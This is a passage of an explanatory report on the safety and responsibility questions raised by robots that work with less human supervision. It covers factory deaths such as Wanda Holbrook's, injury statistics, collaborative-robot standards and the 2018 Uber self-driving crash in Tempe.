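# Robots with less human supervision: the safety and responsibility concerns

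## What it means for a robot to act without direct human control

A robot is a programmable machine that moves and acts on the physical world, usually with the help of sensors. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that most working robots still do one repetitive factory job, such as spraying paint on cars. But newer four-legged robots patrol oil refineries, driverless taxis travel through large cities, and several companies want to put human-shaped robots into homes. People watch these machines from a distance, watch many at once, or don't watch them at all. This raises concerns about safety and responsibility, namely whether anyone can step in before a robot hurts somebody, and who answers for the harm if nobody could.

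### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance. For example, Boston Dynamics, an American maker of legged robots, once released a three-minute video of its robots dancing. According to an article from the European Commission, the company's staff had to script every movement by hand. The robots would have performed the same routine without the music.

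Autonomy means that a machine chooses its own actions from what it senses, within a task that people have set. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Science Robotics*, describes how a walking robot finds its way over rough ground. Cameras and laser scanners supply a map of the terrain. A learned model scores each patch of the map by how hard it would be for that robot to cross, and a planner uses the scores to search for an easy route. A separate controller handles balance and foot placement, updating its commands roughly 50 to 200 times a second. A person sets the destination, but the robot chooses the route and also the footholds, which no person could choose at that speed.

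Autonomy comes in degrees, and a machine can have a great deal of it within a very narrow task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where GPS does not reach. If the drone loses its signal, it should retrace its path and land without help. No person controls it during that flight, but the task is very narrow. The same report describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments, which takes in vital signs and reported symptoms and suggests diagnoses and tests. Diagnosis is far harder than retracing a flight path, but DAISY has very little autonomy because a clinician makes every final judgement.

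How a robot learned a skill is a separate matter from how much control people keep over its use, but rankings that put all robots on a single scale tend to blur the two. One ranking in The Robot Report, a trade publication, places reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error towards a reward) at Level 4 and equates it with full autonomy. But engineers now commonly use reinforcement learning in simulation to teach robots to walk, as Frey and colleagues report, and a robot trained this way can still go exactly where a person with a joystick sends it. The ranking is right, though, that when a machine works out its own solutions, testers can no longer list every behaviour and check each one.

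### How control recedes

A robot is under direct control when a person decides each of its movements. The person may stand beside the robot or operate it over a remote link, which is called teleoperation. An operator in another city who steers every step is still in direct control as long as the link works.

Supervision begins when the machine acts by itself and a person watches, ready to step in. People pay less attention when watching a machine that rarely fails, a problem called automation complacency, so supervision has its own risk even though it looks like the easier job.

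With remote assistance, a distant person answers a robot's question or gives it advice without driving it. For example, a delivery robot might stop in front of a box on the pavement and send a picture to an office, where someone replies that it may pass on the left. The robot then works out the steering itself. But the person sees only what the robot transmits. In an arrangement like this, the person also hears of trouble only after the robot's software detects it, and so won't hear about a hazard that the software misses.

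One person may also look after many machines. Rachman and colleagues illustrate why the ratio matters with a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which means it makes 100 mistakes a day. A person looking after ten such robots would face 1,000 mistakes a day, or about one every minute and a half around the clock. Most would presumably be harmless, but someone would still have to notice any that were not.

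At the lowest level of supervision, no one watches the robot, either because of a staffing choice or because there is no alternative. Rock blocks radio signals, an enemy can jam them, and cables have limited reach, so Frey and colleagues conclude that legged robots in tunnels and in combat need to work without a human in the loop. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest that the Pentagon's research agency held from 2019 to 2021, tested robots under such conditions, and most of the finalist teams included four-legged robots.

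Robots in use shift between degrees of human control, sometimes within a single trip. RIVR, a company whose legged robots carry parcels from the van to the front door, combines teleoperation with shared autonomy. After an accident, what a person could see and still do at that moment therefore matters more than whether the robot is called "autonomous" or "remote-controlled".

### Safe states and answering for harm

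When a person can do less to intervene, safety depends more on how the machine behaves when something breaks. A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. For road vehicles, the usual term is "minimal risk condition". A factory arm can often reach a safe state by standing still, but it can be harder for the mine drone. Cutting the motors would drop it, so after a failure it still has to fly well enough to return and land. On the way it could hit a wall or, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion.

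Frey and colleagues write that engineers struggle even to define a safe state for legged robots when the sensors detect only part of the surroundings. They see a substantial gap between the movements these robots can now perform and those that anyone can formally guarantee are safe.

When harm occurs, "responsible" can mean three things. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the harm, which may be a person, a machine or a gust of wind. Moral responsibility belongs to a person who deserves blame, which normally requires that they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Legal responsibility belongs to whoever the law punishes or requires to pay for the harm, and that can be someone who did nothing blameworthy.

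Causing harm, deserving blame for it and having to pay for it can fall to different parties. If the mine drone starts a fire, the drone is the cause, an engineer who skipped a test may deserve the blame, and the mine's owner may have to pay. IIIA-CSIC's *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, a Spanish research institute's summary of work that began at a 2023 seminar in Germany, takes the position that responsibility in robotics always means human responsibility. That is a sensible rule for designers and employers, but it leaves open what happens when no human meets the conditions for blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

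### Two kinds of risky task

People call a task risky when it endangers whoever does it, as inspecting a nuclear plant or fighting a fire does. They also call a task risky when doing it badly endangers other people, as with surgery or driving.

The main argument for robots, and a strong one, is that they can go into dangerous places instead of workers. Companies already use Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot to inspect mines and energy facilities, including nuclear ones, and a fire brigade has tested the B2, a similar machine from the Chinese maker Unitree. Losing one of these robots down a shaft costs its owner money but injures no one. Frey and colleagues put their price at $30,000 to $90,000 in 2025.

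This argument supports using robots more directly than it supports making them autonomous, because a teleoperated robot also keeps its operator out of danger. Autonomy is worth having where the link between operator and robot fails, as it does underground, or where there are too few operators to steer every machine.

The argument does not carry over to surgery either. Replacing a surgeon with a machine protects the patient only if the machine makes fewer errors. It may well do so, since people get tired and distracted, but that needs its own evidence. Some tasks involve both danger to workers and the risk of harmful errors, like the inspection flight that could set a mine alight. War is the hardest case. Military robots are attractive because they keep soldiers out of danger, but critics whom Frey and colleagues cite reply that these machines make it psychologically easier to kill and lower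 the threshold for starting a conflict.

### How many robots there are

The figure of five million industrial robots comes from the industry's own association. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports that the number in operation rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed during the year. The Romanian outlet DCNews, in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, gives the finer numbers from the federation's annual report: almost 5.08 million in operation and 603,000 installed, 59% of the new ones in China. (Frey and colleagues print 4.28 million, an older count from the same federation.)

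The count of five million factory robots is a poor measure of autonomy, because most of them repeat fixed movements. Robots that work outside factories are more relevant. In *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*, the federation reports that worldwide sales of professional service robots, which include cleaning and transport machines, rose by 24%, though from a smaller base.

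The numbers are much less certain for humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a person. Rachman and colleagues write that about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and that projections for 2026 reach around 82,000. They cite a press release from Yano Research, a Japanese market research firm, for the projection, but give no separate source for the 2024 figure. Other firms roughly agree about 2024. Interact Analysis counts fewer than 2,000 humanoids made that year in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*.

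After that the counts diverge, partly because they measure different things. For 2025, Interact Analysis reports more than 20,000 humanoid robots made. The research firm Omdia puts the number shipped at about 13,000, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Reach 13,000 Last Year... China Leads the Market*. The International Federation of Robotics, in its first count of this category, reports only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, according to DCNews.

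The forecasts for 2026 are even further apart. Bank of America expects 90,000 shipments, according to the same DCNews article, while Berg Insight expects 16,000, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. To reach 82,000, shipments would have to grow about sixfold in a year from Omdia's count. That is a large increase, but forecasters in this market have also guessed too low. Omdia counted more than 10,000 shipments in 2025, two years earlier than its *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted.

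These totals don't show how many humanoids do useful work. Interact Analysis found that real-world use grew by just 10% in the year production grew tenfold. DCNews reports that buyers acquired many of the machines to generate training data for AI models, and carmakers trying out humanoids typically have fewer than ten each. The 82,000 figure is a manufacturing forecast, so for now it gives little indication of how many people will share a room with a humanoid.

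### Who worries, and about what

Roboticists worry that they cannot yet show that such machines will behave safely. The report by Farrell and colleagues, which came out of a five-day workshop with 30 participants in June 2024, describes assurance (producing good evidence that a system is safe) as unresolved for autonomous systems. In one of its 11 case studies, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that catches space debris, including requirements for collision avoidance and grip force. Software monitors caught the faults that the team deliberately introduced, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The 30 participants were verification specialists, who do not represent the whole field and may tend to see the problem they study as unsolved. However, Frey and colleagues, who build and study walking robots,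 independently call safety certification an open problem.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, wrote the ethics section of the *Science Robotics* review. He finds that legged robots mostly raise the same issues as other robots, though some are more serious because of where legged robots can go. One example is war, and he reports the objection that it would be hard to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. He also questions whether engineers and their funders have a democratic mandate, since the public would demand a say if a politician announced plans to change society this much. He supports these points by argument and cites no survey or experiment.

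In the review's policy section, Maike Osborne of the University of Oxford suggests that robots that only walk will probably need minimal oversight. This is in slight tension with the technical section, which reports that nobody can yet certify how such robots walk, and some four-legged ones can carry up to 180 kg.

Care workers are more welcoming than either group. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers online in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Each respondent answered open questions and rated four kinds of robot: those that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. The ratings were generally positive, more so for fetching and heavy lifting than for work that depends on close contact with a patient. In the open answers, caregivers worried about the robots' dependability,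 human oversight and job losses. Respondents judged scenarios, which is easier than trusting a machine with a patient on a busy ward. And because the Americans answered in English and the others in Spanish, the study cannot fully separate differences between countries from differences of language.

Who is in charge matters a lot to people who might use robots at home. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had participants play both the people and the robots of a household in virtual reality, coordinating only by speech. Tensions arose over who should lead a shared task, how much a robot should do on its own, and what personality it should have. Earlier research that the team reviewed suggests why the first two are hard to settle: a person who leads keeps control but has to give instructions constantly, while a robot that leads saves effort but loses trust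 when its decisions are unclear. The study assumes robots that see and speak as well as people do, and people played the robots, so any mistakes were human ones. The sessions therefore reveal more about how people like to divide chores than about how they would cope with a robot that misunderstands a situation.

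## Factory and warehouse robots that work beside people

American factory workers have worked with robots since the early 1960s. For most of that time, employers protected workers by keeping them away from moving robots. Some companies now remove the fences between them and rely on sensors and software to stop robots from hurting people nearby.

### The fence and the interlock

The older method puts a fence around the robot and an interlock on the gate, which is a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens. *I, COBOT*, a 2018 trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, describes this as the most common way to protect workers from robots. The switch may only send a signal to the robot's program, or it may break the control circuit or the power supply to the motors. According to the article, the accepted practice is to cut the motor power. Without power, the motors can't drive the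 arm into anyone, even if the software has a fault.

People who go in to repair something also take a precaution called lockout/tagout. They put a lock and a tag on the door or the power switch so that nobody can restart the machine while they are inside.

This method doesn't require the robot to detect people, but it relies on everyone entering the fenced area through the gate.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

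On 7 July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car parts plant in Michigan. Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the details in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

The assembly line made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. It had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. During production, the walls were partly lowered so robots could pass parts from one zone to the next. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept working.

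Both sides in the lawsuit agreed on what most likely happened. The robot in zone 150 had reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch sat crooked and the robot couldn't pull it out, so the robot stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the fault. To free the robot, she had to stand in zone 140 and steer it with a wired control panel. The correct route was out through one door and in through the other, pressing the button for zone 140 on the way. Instead she climbed over the wall, which the jammed arm had kept from rising. The wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform on her side.

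Because Holbrook had not used the door of zone 140, that zone still had power and a robot from zone 130 could enter it. Sensors in zone 140 checked whether the fixtures that hold parts for welding were empty. A shift of four millimetres could make a full fixture register as empty, and this apparently happened after she moved the jammed robot. A robot from zone 130 came in with a new hitch and crushed her head against the hitch already there. The welding robots then started work on the new part and burned her face. A co-worker found her body soon afterwards.

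According to the court's account of the death at the Michigan factory, the robots were carrying out their programmed steps in response to a false sensor reading. They were automated and made no choices. The control system detected people only by whether a door was open. News coverage such as IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory* gave the impression that a machine had gone out of control.

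Within hours of the accident, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door shut down all the zones around it. That would probably have saved Holbrook, who had entered zone 150 through its door. The change also stops more of the line whenever someone clears a jam, which may be why the original design stopped one zone at a time.

### Who answered for it

Holbrook's employer paid relatively little. Safety regulators fined the company $7,000 in January 2016 after finding that it had not used lockout, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. The company also paid workers' compensation to her husband, William Holbrook, until April 2016, then stopped, arguing that she had acted outside the scope of her employment when she died. He challenged this and the parties settled for $125,000, according to an earlier opinion in the lawsuit (the U.S. District Court for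 the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, November 2020).

Michigan law makes workers' compensation the only remedy against an employer for an injury at work, so in March 2017 Holbrook sued the companies behind the robots and the assembly line. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* lists them as Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate, FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric. Holbrook argued in his complaint that the robot from zone 130 should never have entered zone 140 or tried to load a fixture that already held a part.

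Most of these companies left the case. A judge dismissed one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC, which had made the robots on the line, left by agreement in June 2021. That September, the court dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line and was an affiliate of Holbrook's employer. That left Prodomax, the Canadian firm that designed and built the line, as the only defendant.

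The September 2021 ruling decided two legal questions that matter for other robots. First, Judge Jarbou found that the line's programming counted as a product, or at least as part of a product's design. This hurt Holbrook's case because he could no longer claim ordinary negligence, only product liability, for which Michigan caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent. Courts have largely found that software is not a product, and *Software Liability* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, suggests that this decision may be an outlier. If other courts follow it, people injured by badly programmed robots could sue the programmers under the same rules that apply to defective physical goods.

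Second, Prodomax argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse, but in Michigan a manufacturer is still liable for misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen. The company's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people from crossing between zones. Judge Jarbou concluded that Prodomax had in fact foreseen what Holbrook did, and she let the product claims go ahead.

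She did not decide whether the design was defective, and she allowed that the line may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. But her reasoning matters to anyone who designs a robot, because it means that a written procedure for workers does not by itself protect a designer who knew that people might take a shortcut.

### How many workers robots kill and injure

The standard American count of robot deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Larry Layne, who worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal workplace safety research agency, searched the written descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years.

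At least 24 of the 41 people (58.5%) died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Of these cases, 17 had a description of the job, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which is close to what Holbrook was doing. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. A fence works well during normal production, but it protects people less during repairs because someone has to go inside.

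Layne describes the maintenance figure as a lower bound because many records contained few details. Maintenance appears in 42% of the records from the first half of the period and 73% of those from the second half. He suggests that much of this increase may come from fuller descriptions, so the increase is weak evidence that maintenance became more dangerous.

Forty-one deaths is between one and two a year, in a country where several thousand workers die from injuries every year. The yearly number stayed roughly level over the period while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. But most of the robots in the study seem to have been traditional industrial ones, and only seven were mobile, so the count is a poor guide to the risk from newer robots that share space with people.

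The total also depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992–2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer, presumably because the earlier search used a looser definition. Layne searched by keyword because the federal census had no separate code for robots, and he thinks he missed some cases. No newer national figure has replaced his, and a NIOSH team still cited it in 2026.

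The best recent evidence on injuries comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). The team found 2,399 claims that might involve robots and confirmed 1,076 after three reviewers read each one. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims that involved eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Most injuries were fairly minor, and 85% of claims led to no more than a week off. But six people were left permanently unable to do any work, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

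Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed to the decline. This is plausible, but the claims can't prove it because they don't show how many people worked near robots each year. If fewer Ohioans worked in factories in 2020 than in 2001, claims would have fallen even with no improvement in safety.

The study also reports that about 76% of the claims involved "collaborative" work with a robot, but this category appears to be very broad, so the figure is weak evidence against taking down fences. Collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people, made up only about 3% of industrial robots sold in early 2018, according to Occupational Health & Safety. Most of the claims must therefore have involved ordinary robots that workers loaded, unloaded or tended. In more than half of all claims, it was unclear whether the robot was in a cage.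 Of the rest, 336 involved a robot without a cage and 150 a robot inside one.

Sanders and colleagues analysed 77 robot incidents from 2015 to 2022 that American employers had to report as severe. Their study, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single limb, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. These figures cannot be compared directly because each country and agency defines a reportable injury differently.

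### Limiting the force of a collision

When no fence separates robots from people, engineers rely mainly on two methods. The first allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard it can hit them. The robot moves slowly and has rounded surfaces. It measures the resistance in its joints and stops or pulls back when that resistance rises unexpectedly. The international technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for force and pressure on different parts of the body, so that a collision doesn't cause injury or significant pain.

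Pressure matters as well as force, because a small contact area concentrates the load. A push that is harmless from a padded arm can wound someone if the robot is holding a screwdriver. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests of this at the German Aerospace Center. Researchers ran a lightweight KUKA robot into lamb tissue and artificial skin, sometimes with a knife, needle or screwdriver attached, and in some tests into a human arm. They compared results with and without a system that detected collisions and stopped the robot. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

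The data behind the limits come from experiments on fit, healthy volunteers of working age, a spokesperson for the British standards body told Raconteur, a business magazine. The spokesperson asked whether such data are valid for robots in public places. The data are a reasonable basis for limits in a factory, where most people resemble the volunteers, but a much weaker one in a shop or a care home, where a robot may bump into a toddler or someone with brittle bones.

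### Keeping a safe distance

The second method prevents contact by making the robot slow down or stop as a person approaches. Laser scanners or cameras measure the distance between them. If it falls below a protective distance, the robot has to stop before the person can reach it. The calculation allows for the fact that both of them keep moving in the meantime:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + margins

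Here S is the protective distance, v_h the person's speed and v_r the robot's speed. The robot takes time t_r to react, including the time its sensors take to detect the person, then travels a distance d_s during the time t_s it takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the second is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake. The margins cover errors in measuring the person's and robot's positions, and the chance that someone stretches out an arm before the sensor detects it.

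The standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The table shows three cases without margins. Each assumes that the robot slows at a constant rate, so its stopping distance is half its speed multiplied by its stopping time.

| Robot's speed | Reaction time | Stopping time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | about 0.4 m |
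| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | about 2.4 m |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance in every row. A robot that takes longer to stop therefore needs much more room, even if it hardly moves while stopping. The table also shows why a robot can work close to people if it slows down in stages as they approach. At 2 m/s it must stay almost two and a half metres away, but when it moves very slowly, someone can come within arm's reach.

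The calculated distance is sufficient only if the assumptions behind it hold. Someone running at 3 m/s towards the robot in the second row would need about 1.8 m instead of 1.1 m. The sensors also have to detect the person, including a hand or foot that enters the area before the rest of the body. And the formula assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped, which is true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of a machine that has to balance.

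This method could have protected Wanda Holbrook where the interlock did not. A sensor monitoring zone 140 would have responded to her however she got in, as long as the machinery didn't block its view. It would have complicated the repair, though, because she had to stand near a powered robot to move it. Standards address this with special modes in which a technician holds the controls and the robot moves only slowly. But such a mode protects the technician only from the robot being controlled, and a different robot killed Holbrook.

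### What the 2025 standard changed

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the system a company builds around it. A 2025 revision moved the rules for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard. It also specified more precisely how reliable each safety function must be, and added cybersecurity requirements, since an attacker who can alter a robot's settings may be able to switch off its protection.

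The revision also uses the word "collaborative" to describe an application rather than a robot. This reflects a point that buyers can easily miss, which is that safety depends on how the robot is used. A lightweight arm with force limits may be safe for handing over plastic caps but dangerous with a blade attached. The company that installs the robot therefore has to assess the whole job, including the tool, the parts, the layout and the people nearby.

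This approach assumes a known task. The installer estimates how badly each hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily they could avoid it. To calculate the protective distance, the installer needs the robot's speed and stopping time, which depend on what it is carrying. To check the force limits, the installer needs to know which surface could hit which part of the body. An engineer can measure all of this for a robot that moves the same parts along the same path all day.

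Setting safe limits is much harder if the robot chooses its own movements or picks up objects that nobody listed in advance. One approach is to set the distance between robot and person for the worst case, assuming the heaviest load, the longest reach and the highest speed. This works, but the robot then spends much of its time moving slowly or standing still. Another is to keep the safety system separate from the software that plans the movements, so that a simple monitor can stop the arm whatever the planner does. This suits distance limits fairly well, since the monitor needs only the person's position and how quickly the robot can stop. It helps less with force limits, because a force that is safe with a blunt tool can injure someone if the robot has picked up a kitchen knife.

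The robot also has to distinguish people from objects. In 2023 a robotic arm in South Korea killed a man after misidentifying him as a box of vegetables, Raconteur reports. A force limit or a person sensor on a separate system is meant to prevent such accidents, because it doesn't rely on the robot to correctly identify what is in front of it.

ISO standards are voluntary, unlike the EU's Machinery Regulation. But American safety inspectors are generally satisfied if an employer meets the national version of ISO 10218, according to Occupational Health & Safety. A member of the British committee on robot standards told Raconteur that existing standards are not keeping up with newer machines such as humanoids.

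### Do robots make the workplace safer overall?

Studies of robot accidents count the injuries that robots cause but leave out those they prevent. A machine that takes over heavy lifting, for example, may save many workers from back injuries. Economists have tried to measure both effects by comparing injury rates between workplaces or workers with more and less exposure to robots.

Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang (2022) found in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* that greater exposure to industrial robots was associated with lower injury rates, particularly in manufacturing, according to Marciniak's summary in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). German workers with greater exposure had a 5% lower risk of reporting a disability and did 4% less highly physical work, with no significant effect on their mental burden. Dinerstein reports these figures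 from the working paper in *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*.

These improvements are modest but worthwhile, and they fit the idea that robots take over the most physical tasks. However, they are hard to interpret. "Exposure" in this kind of research measures how many robots an industry or area has installed, not whether a particular person worked beside one. Injury rates can also fall because the most dangerous jobs disappear. That still improves safety, but some of the workers who lost those jobs may be worse off in other ways. Marciniak cites research that found job and wage losses in American areas with more robots, and other research that found German manufacturing lost jobs while total local employment did not fall in the same way.

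The evidence from warehouses is more mixed. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that warehouse robotics reduced severe injuries but increased less severe ones. Whether workers are better off overall depends on how one weighs the two. A crushed foot is far worse than a sore wrist, but a sore wrist that comes back every week can also end someone's working life.

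### The complaint about pace

The warehouse result supports a common complaint from workers and unions that automation speeds up the work left for people. In many warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to a worker who stands at a station and picks out items. The worker no longer has to walk the aisles or push a loaded cart, but walking also gave the body a rest from reaching and gripping. Now the next shelf arrives as soon as the last one leaves. Software can record every pick, so managers can easily raise the target.

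The Ohio claims contain some evidence of this kind of harm in factories. About a fifth of them (222) were for overexertion, a category that includes lifting robot equipment and making repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts. The average overexertion claim cost about $10,100, almost twice as much as the average claim for being struck or caught by something. A worker who strains a shoulder keeping up with a robot may never touch it, so a fence, a force limit or a protective distance would not prevent the injury.

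Employers reply that robots take over the most punishing parts of the job, which were injuring people before the robots arrived. They add that labour shortages make some of these jobs hard to fill. Suresh and colleagues cite a review of 63 cases in which small manufacturers installed robots as a health and safety measure. In most cases, automation made workers more productive and reduced the strains that damage muscles and joints. But firms that buy robots to protect workers may be more careful than firms that buy them to increase output, so these results may be more favourable than usual.

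Both sides can be right, because the pace of work depends on the company's targets as well as the robot. A company can use the time a robot saves to let people work more comfortably, or raise the target until they are as tired as before. The fall in severe injuries is a strong reason to keep the robots, but the rise in lesser ones is a reason to limit targets, rotate people between tasks and schedule proper breaks. Marciniak argues that workers' representatives should be able to negotiate over monitoring, performance targets and staffing before a company installs a system. He also cites research across European countries that links robots to a reduced sense of meaning and autonomy at work in some settings, an effect that a safety inspector would be unlikely to notice.

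Temporary workers are in a weak position to negotiate any of this. In the Ohio data, 114 of the 158 claims from the service sector came from people employed by temporary agencies, and 98 of those people were working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often don't know the workplace well and may not have had enough safety training. Holbrook was an experienced technician with a written procedure for entering each zone, and she still took a shortcut that killed her. Someone in their first week on a similar line may not know that the other zones keep running.

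## The Tempe crash of 2018: a person employed to watch the machine

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The machinery that killed Wanda Holbrook had no way of detecting her, but Uber's car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not the company.

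The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. NTSB investigators had the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the operator.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with extra cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the central strip on the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

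| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (standing still) | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions | |
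| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer around her; braking delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds |
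| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Vasquez pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changes of classification were so harmful because the software predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the classification. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software then predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When it kept the same classification for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

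The software also never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might have helped, because it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movements if the classification stayed the same. However, its designers had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for someone away from a crosswalk. The omission was strange, because Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

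### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to step in. The car gave her no signal that the delay had started.

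After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. A car that was certain to hit someone would therefore brake less hard than one that could still stop, even though people are more likely to survive being hit at a lower speed.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, with that limit in place, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the brakes had reached the software's maximum force at once, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

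The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. They did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These are best-case results, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

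After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and it left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The test was easier to pass because engineers had already studied the crash, but the result does show that the car's sensors had collected enough information in time.

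### What the operator was doing

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. According to the NTSB, she had put her phone there, and records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

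Vasquez and her lawyers disputed this account, though their explanations also had her looking away from the road. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data showed no such activity. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

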